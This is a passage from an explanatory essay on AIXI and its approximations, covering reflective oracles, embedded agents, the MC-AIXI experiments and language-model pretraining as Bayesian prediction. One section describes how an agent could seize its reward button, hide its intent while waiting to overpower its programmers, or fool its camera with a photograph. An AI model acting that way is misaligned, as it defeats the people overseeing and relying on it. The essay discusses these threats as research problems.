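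The players lack a grain of truth, a condition that Kim and Lee's theorem also requires. Players have a grain of truth if they give some probability to each other's actual strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who meet this condition in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition is hard to meet. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Consider the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another one of them, so the players have a grain of truth. But if the list also includes copying the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be on it.

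In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) found a much larger class of strategies that meets the condition. It includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian agents that consider the entire class. They built the class with a reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee later used for their agent. The oracle answers whether a given program outputs a 1 with probability above some number $p$, even if the program uses the same oracle.

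A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output a 1 or a 0, and then output the opposite. Random answers with equal odds avoid the paradox, because the program then outputs each digit half of the time and neither is more likely. The rules permit this because they require a definite answer only when the true probability is above or below $p$, and allow any answer when it is exactly $p$.

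An agent can use this oracle to find which of two actions has the higher expected reward. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The agent's policy is then a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs the agent considers.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit computable. Their procedure fixes answers to the first $k$ questions with a precision of $2^{-k}$, runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, and checks that the answers are consistent. If it can't extend the answers to the next question, it changes earlier ones. It revises each answer only finitely many times.

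Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. It has better computability than researchers have proved for exact AIXI. But it still assumes unlimited computation, so it offers little guidance on how an agent should improve its own hardware or reasoning.

A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good play. In matching pennies, suitable dogmatic priors can make one Bayesian player repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, although the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because both believe that any change would lead to hell. Leike and colleagues avoid this by using Thompson sampling agents, which approach an equilibrium even if they don't know the game in advance. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form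 (Un)Known Games* acknowledges that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one for Bayesian players who know the game.

### Agents that see themselves in others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. An agent's choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do.

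In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent play each other. Let each player get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who treats the other's move as independent always gains by defecting. But suppose that the other player makes the same choice with probability $s$, whatever that choice is. Cooperating is then worth $3s$, and defecting is worth

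$$s+5(1-s)=5-4s$$

Cooperation is better when $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies $s$ is 1, so they cooperate and get 3 each instead of 1.

The universal prior favours such similarities because they shorten the description of the world. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but an agent and its copy take little more than 1,000. Critics can object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so their similarity should not count as a reason to cooperate. This is an old dispute between evidential decision theory, which the embedded agents follow, and causal decision theory. More computation can't resolve it, because the two theories differ on which quantity to compute.

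Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. A reflective oracle guarantees the grain of truth while still letting the agents consider every computable universe. Because they rely on this oracle, no ordinary computer can run these agents exactly. They are an ideal for embedded agents, much as AIXI is for agents outside their world.

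### Why an agent may seize its reward channel

AIXI's equation adds up rewards regardless of how they were produced. Suppose a programmer sends a reward by pressing a button whenever the agent does something useful. The programmer, the button and its wire are parts of the environment, and the agent can act on them.

If the programmer presses the button in one cycle out of ten, an agent with 1,000 cycles left can expect a total reward of about 100 from doing its job. If it took control of the button, it could get 1,000. Even if a failed attempt meant no further reward, trying would be worthwhile as long as the chance of success was above 10%. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed, so greater intelligence makes the problem worse.

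Demski and Garrabrant call this problem wireheading. Punishing the agent for suspicious behaviour may only teach it to wait. Soares expects a sufficiently capable agent to keep its programmers satisfied while it looks for a way to overpower them. AIXI won't necessarily do this, because its prior may assign the plan too low a chance of success, but nothing in its definition penalizes the plan.

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence counts reward the same way even if the agent gets it by stealing the reward button. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents with high scores are likely to be good at seizing the channel that delivers their observations. Such an agent is highly intelligent according to premise 1 of the argument, but it may be useless to the people who built it.

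### Specifying what the agent should want

A reward signal that nobody could tamper with would still have to reward the right thing. Soares gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make diamond. Diamond has an exact definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, which makes it much easier to define than most human goals. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and nothing in them marks which part of the calculation represents an atom. If the best hypothesis is a simulation of quantum physics, it may contain no separate objects that match the definition.

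Daniel Dewey proposed a partial remedy in 2011. An agent can evaluate each plan with its current utility function, a rule that assigns values to outcomes, instead of predicting future reward signals. It then has no reason to hack the function, because its current function assigns a low value to doing so. The designers still have to supply the function or a safe way to learn it.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* adapts AIXI to this kind of goal. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations, and the agent maximises expected utility. Maximising reward becomes a special case, and the environment no longer has to provide rewards.

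Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose pressing a button for the first time in cycle $t$ is worth $1-1/t$, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and in cycle 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. The paper excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, meaning that histories must have nearly equal values if they agree for long enough.

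The designers also have to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop producing output. They can interpret the end of the output as the agent's death, or as ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. In the earlier example with the risky action, rewards are always 1 or 2. If the end means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, which raises the value to 4/3. The safe action is worth 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the risk only under the second interpretation.

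This version of AIXI has no reward button, but deceptive observations are still a problem. If its utility function counts smiling faces in a video, the agent could score highly by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. To prevent this, the utility function would have to depend on what is actually in front of the camera, but the history contains only what the camera recorded. Designers can use a general utility function to specify a goal, but they still have to work out what that function should be.

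### Whether ordinary tasks are affected

Very little useful work requires an agent to understand its own processor. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Nobody had to solve naturalized induction first, because people maintained the hardware and the systems had clear inputs and outputs. Animals also avoid injury without a theory of embedded agency because they evolved to feel pain and fear, and engineers can similarly build a penalty for damage into an AI system.

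So the reply that embeddedness doesn't matter for ordinary tasks is largely right if somebody else keeps the agent running and its work doesn't depend on how other agents reason about it. The reply is weaker for negotiation and other tasks that mix cooperation with competition. Meulemans and colleagues write that robust learning in these mixed settings remains unsolved, and that the most impressive results with several learning agents come from pure competition or pure cooperation.

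An agent that seizes its own reward button doesn't lack capability. But people want an agent to complete the task they had in mind, and even a simple search can find another way to score well. In a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, an evolutionary search had to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. It produced a radio instead, which used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search had no model of itself or its surroundings, yet it exploited a part of the physical world that a simulation of the circuit would probably have left out. More computing power helps a search find both intended and unintended solutions, so people still have to specify the goal well enough to exclude the ones they don't want.

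## What the MC-AIXI experiments showed

AIXI can't run on any computer, but researchers have built agents that keep the form of its equation and replace the two parts that make it impossible to calculate. Veness, Ng and colleagues tested the best known, MC-AIXI, on nine small games and mazes in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010). MC-AIXI replaces the set of all programs with a family of simple prediction rules called context trees. It also samples some of the possible futures at random (the "MC" stands for Monte Carlo) instead of computing exact expectimax. The experiments are directly relevant to the claim that only computing power is missing, because the researchers could give the agent more computation and see what improved.

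### Predicting from the last few bits

MC-AIXI encodes its actions, observations and rewards as one string of bits, and it predicts each bit of an observation or reward from the bits just before it. A context tree specifies which of those recent bits each prediction depends on. The simplest tree uses none of them and has the same probability for every prediction. Another tree has one probability for when the last bit was 0 and another for when it was 1. Larger trees also use the bit before that, and they may do so for only one value of the last bit. No tree uses more than the last $D$ bits, where $D$ is a fixed number called the depth.

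With a depth of 2 there are five possible trees. Each is described in bits, with a 1 wherever the tree branches and a 0 wherever it stops before depth 2. Each extra bit halves the tree's weight, as in the universal prior. The tree that never branches takes 1 bit and gets a weight of 1/2. The other four take 3 bits each and get 1/8 each.

The trees estimate their probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a certain context, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is

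$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

This is 1/2 before any data, 3/4 after a single 1, 5/6 after two and 7/8 after three.

Suppose the history is 01010101. The first two bits serve only as context, so the trees predict only the other six, three zeros and three ones. The tree with no questions treats all six bits as one group and gives the sequence a probability of 5/1024. The other four trees separate the bits that followed a 1, which were all zeros, from the bits that followed a 0, which were all ones. Each group has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, so these trees give the sequence a probability of 25/256, which is 20 times as high.

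The four trees started with a combined weight of 1/2, the same as the tree with no questions. By Bayes' rule, they now have a probability of 20/21 and the simplest tree has 1/21. They give a probability of 7/8 to the next bit being a 0, while the simplest tree gives 1/2. The agent uses the weighted average:

$$\tfrac{1}{21}\times\tfrac12+\tfrac{20}{21}\times\tfrac78=\tfrac67$$

Going through the trees one at a time soon becomes impossible as the maximum depth grows. There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and 458,330 of depth up to 5. For depths up to 96, the largest in the experiments, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits.

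Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, calculates the same average without listing the trees. It stores a single large tree with a node for every context, such as "the last bit was a 1". Let $K_n$ be the probability that counting gives to the bits seen in context $n$, and let $n0$ and $n1$ be the two contexts that look one bit further back. The value of the node is then

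$$P_n=\tfrac12 K_n+\tfrac12 P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

The first term covers all the trees that stop at this context, and the second covers all those that ask another question. At the maximum depth, $P_n$ is simply $K_n$. In the example, the nodes for "last bit 0" and "last bit 1" both have a value of 5/16, so the value at the top is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac{5}{1024}+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{5}{16}\times\tfrac{5}{16}=\tfrac{105}{2048}$$

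If the next bit is a 0, this value changes to 90/2048. The ratio of the two is 6/7, the same prediction as before.

A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, which is 97 nodes for a depth of 96. The computation for each bit therefore grows only in proportion to the depth $D$, although the number of trees grows faster than exponentially, and no increase in hardware could have achieved this.

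MC-AIXI uses a separate large tree for each bit of the observation and reward. Like AIXI, it treats its own actions as given rather than predicting them.

### Planning by sampling futures

Exact expectimax would be infeasible even with these fast predictions. In the largest test, a version of Pacman, the action, observation and reward of one cycle take up 26 bits. A plan that covers every combination for four cycles would have up to $2^{104}$ branches, about $2\times10^{31}$. MC-AIXI's search method, ρUCT, used only 500 simulated futures per move. It extends UCT, a 2006 algorithm that had already worked well in computer Go.

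Each simulation adds a little to a search tree, which starts at the present:

1. The search follows the tree of futures it has already explored. It chooses the agent's actions with a formula, and it draws the environment's responses at random from the predictions of the context trees.
2. When it reaches a future it has not visited before, it adds that future to the search tree.
3. It continues from there with random actions until it reaches the horizon.
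4. It adds up the rewards along the way and uses the total to update the average for every position it passed through.

The formula in step 1 selects the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\hat V_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

where $\hat V_a$ is the average total reward after that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $T$ is the number of simulations that have passed through this position, $T_a$ is the number that tried $a$ there, and $C$ is a constant that the programmer chooses.

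Suppose that 90 simulations have gone left, with an average of 0.6, and 10 have gone right, with an average of 0.5. With $C=0.5$, left scores 0.71 and right scores 0.84, so the next simulation goes right. If right keeps averaging 0.5, the search returns to left after 16 more tries of right. The search thus tries promising actions most often but never rules any action out. With more simulations, the averages approach the values that exact expectimax would calculate from the same predictions.

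During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees with the imagined observations and rewards, then reverses the updates. Its plans therefore take into account what it would learn from acting on them, as AIXI's do.

In each cycle, the complete agent searches for an action with ρUCT, takes the best one it has found (or occasionally a random one), receives an observation and a reward, and learns from them by updating the context trees. The time per cycle doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running, so it can continue for millions of cycles.

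### Where the agent provably learns

Veness and colleagues proved that the predictions converge on the truth if the next observation and reward depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles, the rule that produces them never changes, and $D$ is large enough. After $n$ cycles, the total squared error is then at most proportional to $\log n$, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero.

For the agent to act well, the environment must also let it recover from every mistake, which excludes traps like the door that locks behind the agent. An agent that plans exactly over its whole remaining life then approaches the best possible average reward as that life gets longer. The authors admit that applying this result to MC-AIXI "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem assumes a list of hypotheses, while the counting formula allows for a continuous range of probabilities. That is probably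 a technicality, but the agent in the experiments also looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead rather than over its whole remaining life, which matters more.

Even some of the test problems fall outside the theorem. In one of them, the agent moves around a 4×4 grid where every observation is identical, so it has to work out its position from its past moves and rewards. If it walked to the top left corner and then stepped back and forth for thousands of cycles, whether a later move reached the rewarding square would still depend on that walk to the corner. The agent did well anyway, but only because a sensible policy doesn't require such a long memory.

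### The nine test problems

All the experiments ran on one workstation with two four-core 2.53 GHz processors and 24 GB of memory. The agent first learned while taking many random actions. Veness and colleagues then turned off this exploration and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles.

The experiments also included two mazes simpler than the 4×4 grid. In another problem, Tiger, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once is worth −6.5 on average, but after two matching reports it is worth about +6.7, so the agent has to learn to listen more than once. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting in a chair,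 and it must stand up before opening a door.

Three problems were games against an opponent. The opponent in tic-tac-toe moved at random, and the one in rock-paper-scissors played rock again whenever it had just won with rock. The third game, Kuhn poker, uses only three cards and allows a single bet of one chip. The ninth problem was Pacman.

The table lists what MC-AIXI needed for near-optimal results in the first eight problems. The last two columns compare MC-AIXI's average reward per cycle with that of a simpler planner that used the same predictions and number of simulations.

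| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with one-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
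| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These were good results for a general learner in 2010. The agent started without the rules of the games, and it matched or beat two rival methods on all eight problems. One rival, U-Tree, sorts histories into states by testing whether they lead to different rewards. These tests took so long that U-Tree could not run for many cycles. The other, Active-LZ, predicts with a method from data compression. It learned much more slowly and could not handle tic-tac-toe because it had to go through all 19,683 possible observations in every cycle.

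The results are less impressive given how much experience the agent had. In tic-tac-toe, it played for half a million cycles, or roughly 100,000 games, against an opponent that doesn't try to win. A person sees that a board is essentially the same after a quarter turn, but the turned board is encoded in different bits, so the context trees have to learn about it largely from scratch. In Kuhn poker, the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average, and it needs a great many rounds to estimate the odds accurately enough to win that much.

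### When deeper planning helped

One-step search tries each possible first action many times, each time following it with random actions up to the horizon. It then takes the action with the highest average reward. It looks as far ahead as ρUCT but never works out what the agent should do after the first action.

This ruined its performance in Extended Tiger. Standing up is useful only if the agent then opens the correct door. An agent that acts at random after standing up will often open the tiger's door, so standing up looked like a mistake. The average reward of −0.97 is close to the −1 per cycle that an agent would earn by only listening.

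One-step search shows the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors, though the difference is smaller. While the opponent plays at random, all three moves have the same expected result in that round. But scissors loses to rock a third of the time, and the opponent then plays rock again, which the agent can beat with paper. An agent that exploits this gets an average of one certain win for every three ordinary rounds, or 0.25 per round. MC-AIXI reached this average, and one-step search got 0.20.

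In the other six problems, ρUCT did no better, or only very slightly better, than one-step search. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of problems, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. They also found that 1,000 simulations per move were enough for good performance on most problems.

### Pacman

Their version of Pacman was much harder, with a 17×17 maze, four ghosts and about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could not see the whole maze. In each cycle it received 16 bits encoding the adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active.

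In a version of Pac-Man, MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. Its results improved with more experience and with more simulations per move, so its developers were optimistic that extra computing power would help.

But the agent sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food nearby and no ghosts in sight. This is unsurprising, because at 26 bits per cycle its 96-bit context covered fewer than four past cycles, and its search looked only four cycles ahead. With such a short memory, it couldn't build a map of the maze, so it had little to go on when it sensed nothing useful.

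The agent also didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues consider a gap in its play. But they list no reward for eating a ghost, so chasing one could have helped only indirectly.

### What a faster computer would change

On a computer a million times faster, MC-AIXI could run 500 million simulations per move instead of 500, or use contexts of about 96 million bits instead of 96, in the same time per move.

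More simulations would bring the agent's choices closer to those of exact expectimax using the context trees' predictions instead of AIXI's. Once the search had found the best action according to those predictions, further simulations would not improve the choice. With $D$ fixed, more experience brings the agent's predictions closer to those of the best context tree of that depth, which may be far from the true environment.

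A larger $D$ allows better trees, but a context tree is a poor way to express many simple rules. For example, the reward might be 1 whenever the last 20 bits contain an even number of ones. A program for this rule needs only a few lines, so AIXI could learn it quickly. A context tree needs a separate entry for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible combinations, because changing any one of the bits changes the answer. Describing this tree takes about two million bits, so its prior weight is around $2^{-2{,}000{,}000}$, and the agent has to encounter most of the combinations before it can predict well. A rule that used the last 40 bits would have about a trillion combinations, as many as the 40-bit lock described earlier.

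A faster computer lets the agent gather experience faster when the environment is a simulation, as it was in all these experiments. But it can't speed up an environment that runs at its own pace, such as a patient responding to treatment.

Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will do badly in any environment that small context trees can't predict well, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Two photographs of the same room never match bit for bit, so a context tree soon assigns them to different contexts. An agent needs a different kind of hypothesis to recognise the room.

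### Settings chosen by hand

The researchers also made decisions that AIXI's equation is supposed to determine. MC-AIXI would decide when to explore in the same way as AIXI if it could plan far enough ahead. But an agent that plans at most 12 cycles ahead will rarely find exploration worthwhile.

Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions. In cycle $t$ of the learning phase, the agent acted at random with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, and they chose $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ separately for each problem. Less than 1% of its actions were still random after 500 cycles in the one-dimensional maze, while about 61% were still random after 500,000 cycles in tic-tac-toe. The context depth also varied by problem, from 32 to 96 bits, as did the horizon, from 2 to 12 cycles.

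The authors describe their full Bayesian solution to exploration as computationally intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically short. Here, computing power was what they lacked. If they could have searched much further ahead, they could have left exploration to the agent, although it might still have explored too little, as AIXI can.

### Better questions about the past

Veness and colleagues suggested that a context tree could branch on questions about the past other than what the most recent bits were. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, developed this idea into an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its trees can use any yes-or-no question about the history that is expressible in a formal logic. The agent can then learn the rule about 20 bits in a few cycles, using a tree with only one question, "Is the number of ones even?"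 But somebody has to include that question in the set available to the agent.

One experiment tested the agent on a simulated epidemic. The disease spread through a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, and the agent received only unreliable test results. At each step it could do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine part of the population. These measures and positive tests reduced its reward, and it received a large reward for ending the epidemic.

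The researchers generated 1,489 possible questions, such as whether the infection rate in some group was above a certain level. A selection procedure then kept the ones that best predicted rewards. When vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine people almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were strong, it mostly vaccinated people and quarantined them only at certain moments.

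With a standard method for selecting questions, called Random Forest, the agent's performance got worse during training. The agent had the same planner and the same list of 1,489 questions to choose from, so the choice of questions determined whether it learned.

The agent also never discovered that vaccinating someone more than twice was useless. The available questions didn't provide enough information to show this, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues expected that better knowledge of the problem would fix it. They call the results strong evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents, but also write that finding a good practical approximation was still an open problem after twenty years.

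### Adding knowledge during training

A fixed set of hypotheses causes errors that more data can't remove. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) tried to avoid these errors by letting a person supply new hypotheses while the agent is running. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, combines several models and gives more weight to those that predict rewards well. A new model starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted past rewards as well as the agent did. This lets it compete with older models, but it soon loses influence if it predicts badly.

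The experiments simulated the human expert. Every 4,000 steps, the researchers replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one. At first, 5% of the questions in a new model came from a list of informative questions, and this share rose by 5 percentage points with each replacement. In the epidemic and in a small taxi-driving task, the agent made no progress until it received useful models, but it ended far ahead of two methods based on decision trees. In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, U-Tree was more stable.

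Yang-Zhao and colleagues also prove that their agent's reward estimates come close to those of the best sequence of models it has received. The usefulness of this guarantee depends entirely on the quality of those models. The researchers name the "transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert" as a key limitation and suggest automating part of the expert's work.

AIXI needs no such expert, because its hypotheses include every program. Both agents got better results from better questions, but an approximation loses the ability to find those questions when it replaces all programs with context trees. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still gives MC-AIXI and these two successors as its examples of AIXI approximations.

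### An agent that skips the search

In 2026, Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI with AIQI-CTW, a computable version of their universal agent AIQI. Both agents use context tree weighting, but AIQI-CTW, like AIQI, predicts its future rewards directly, so it doesn't have to simulate futures.

The experiments comparing AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI used three of the problems from 2010: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. In all three, AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI for the same running time, over 8 runs with different random seeds.

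However, Kim and Lee ran MC-AIXI with much less search and experience than it had needed for near-optimal play, to keep the running time manageable.

| Problem | Simulations per move for near-optimal play (2010) | Simulations per move in 2026 | Cycles for near-optimal play (2010) | Cycles in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 5,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 250 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
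| 4×4 grid | 500 | 40 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles on each problem. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their results therefore show that AIQI-CTW makes better use of a small amount of computation than MC-AIXI does, but not that it would outperform MC-AIXI with a large amount.

The comparison is also weak evidence about harder problems. AIQI-CTW used contexts of 32, 42 and 96 bits, the same as MC-AIXI in 2010, so it can't learn a rule that depends on anything further back. None of these papers reports a run of MC-AIXI on a vastly larger computer, which would have most directly tested whether it lacked only computing power. MC-AIXI's successors improved on it by changing what the agent predicts or which conditions its trees can test.

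## Whether large trained models approximate universal induction

MC-AIXI's context trees could not learn many rules that take only a few lines of code. Large neural networks can express far more of these rules, and AI systems built on them have solved problems much harder than small games and mazes. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Lean's community confirmed the proof a day later, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

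Because of this success, the strongest current form of the claim that only computing power is missing is that developers already follow AIXI's design as far as their hardware allows. On this view, training a large network to predict takes the place of Solomonoff induction, and the search and reinforcement learning added afterwards take the place of expectimax. If so, more computing power should bring these systems closer to AIXI.

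### Why minimising loss leads to Bayesian prediction

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

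The predictions with the lowest loss are the ones that Bayes' rule would give, even though nobody programs hypotheses, a prior or Bayes' rule into the network.

Suppose a trainer has a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. The trainer picks one at random, tosses it four times, and repeats this until there are 1,600 sequences. About 800 come from the two-headed coin, and all of them begin with three heads. Of the fair coin's 800 sequences, about 100 begin with three heads, and about 50 of those continue with a fourth. So about 850 of the 900 sequences that begin with three heads, or 17/18, continue with a fourth.

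When an event has a frequency of $p$ and the network gives it a probability of $q$, the average loss is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. This is lowest when $q=p$, so the best prediction after three heads is 17/18. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After three heads, the coin is two-headed with a probability of 8/9, and

$$\tfrac89\times1+\tfrac19\times\tfrac12=\tfrac{17}{18}$$

The network gets there from frequencies alone, without anyone telling it that there are two coins.

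The general argument takes three steps. Let the training data come from many sources, and let a share $w(\mu)$ of the sequences come from the source $\mu$. The probability of drawing a particular sequence $x$ is then the mixture

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

The average loss of a network that gives $x$ the probability $q(x)$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_x \xi(x)\,[-\ln q(x)]\;=\;\sum_x \xi(x)\ln\frac{1}{\xi(x)}\;+\;\sum_x \xi(x)\ln\frac{\xi(x)}{q(x)}$$

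The first part measures how unpredictable the data are and is the same for every network. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $\xi$. So training that reaches the lowest possible loss produces the mixture $\xi$.

At each step, the mixture's prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by each source's probability given the data so far. A network with fixed weights can thus still learn from its input, because its predictions change as it receives more text.

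If the sources are programs and a program of $\ell$ bits supplies a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the data, then $\xi$ is the universal prior. Perfect training on such data would produce Solomonoff induction. Researchers call this amortised inference, meaning that the developer does most of the computation once, during training, instead of running every program again before each prediction.

### What can keep a network from the ideal

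The argument shows which predictions have the lowest loss, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them. Suppose the bits are random, and the reward is 1 whenever some unknown selection of the last 100 bits contains an even number of ones. There are $2^{100}$ possible selections, and each observation rules out about half of those remaining, so an ideal learner needs little more than 100 observations. An ordinary program can find the selection in a fraction of a second by solving simultaneous equations.

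Gradient descent does badly here because it needs partly correct guesses to do better than completely wrong ones. A selection with one wrong bit predicts the reward correctly only half the time, no better than a selection that is wrong throughout. Training a network directly on this task therefore gives almost no information about which way to change its weights.

Rare failures also barely change the average loss. If a context comes up once in a billion tokens and a bad prediction there adds 10 to the loss on that token, the average rises by only 0.00000001. But AIXI may need a good prediction in such a context to choose well, for instance when it considers an action that nobody in the training data has taken.

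It is also hard to measure how far a network remains from the ideal, because researchers can observe the total loss but usually not the part due to the unpredictability of the data. If the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the network has moved exactly 0.1 closer to the mixture on the same data. Whether the remaining gap is 0.01 or 0.7 depends on how predictable human text and code are, which nobody knows.

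### Training on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, tried the most direct version of the idea in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a minimal programming language, ran each one for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output. They proved that the target of this training approaches Solomonoff induction as the limits on program length and running time increase. Many ways of sampling the programs give a universal prior, not just fair coin tosses.

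For comparison, they trained the same types of network on two easier kinds of data. One came from randomly chosen context trees, for which context tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI, gives nearly optimal Bayesian predictions. The other came from tasks such as reversing a string of symbols.

The larger networks came close to the Bayesian answer on the context tree data. On the outputs of random programs, larger networks predicted better than smaller ones, and some of what they learned carried over to the other tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did worse on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

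The context tree result is good evidence for the argument about loss, because the researchers could compare the networks' predictions with the right answer. The results on random programs are harder to interpret. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions for these programs, so the experiment could show that larger networks did better but not how close they came to Solomonoff induction. Short random programs also tend to print simple patterns, which a network may predict well without being able to discover anything as complicated as a law of physics.

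### Human text as training data

Commercial developers train on text that people wrote, not on random programs. Genewein and colleagues, citing a separate 2026 work led by Genewein, take the view that this kind of pretraining approximates universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Compression and prediction are equivalent here because a standard coding method can store a symbol of probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Text on the internet reflects many processes, from tax rules to chess games, and a network has to model them to predict the text well.

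A 2023 experiment suggests that such a predictor can be useful well outside its training data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs and recordings of speech. Chinchilla reduced the images to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced the speech to 16%, compared with 30% for FLAC, a format designed for sound.

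Those figures don't include the size of Chinchilla itself. Its 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than most files people want to compress. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, so by that measure Chinchilla is a very long hypothesis. The training code is short, but it can reproduce the weights only with the training data, which contains knowledge that people gathered over centuries.

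A language model therefore approaches a mixture over the sources of its data. This mixture resembles the universal prior only to the extent that the internet resembles the output of random programs, and nobody has measured how closely it does. In practice the difference is mostly an advantage, because a prior learned from human writing gives high probability to the kinds of hypotheses that people have found useful, but it also makes the model less universal than AIXI and more dependent on what people already know.

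### Self-AIXI

A predictor alone doesn't choose actions. AIXI chooses them by expectimax, a second enormous calculation on top of the universal prior. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, showed how prediction could replace much of the expectimax calculation.

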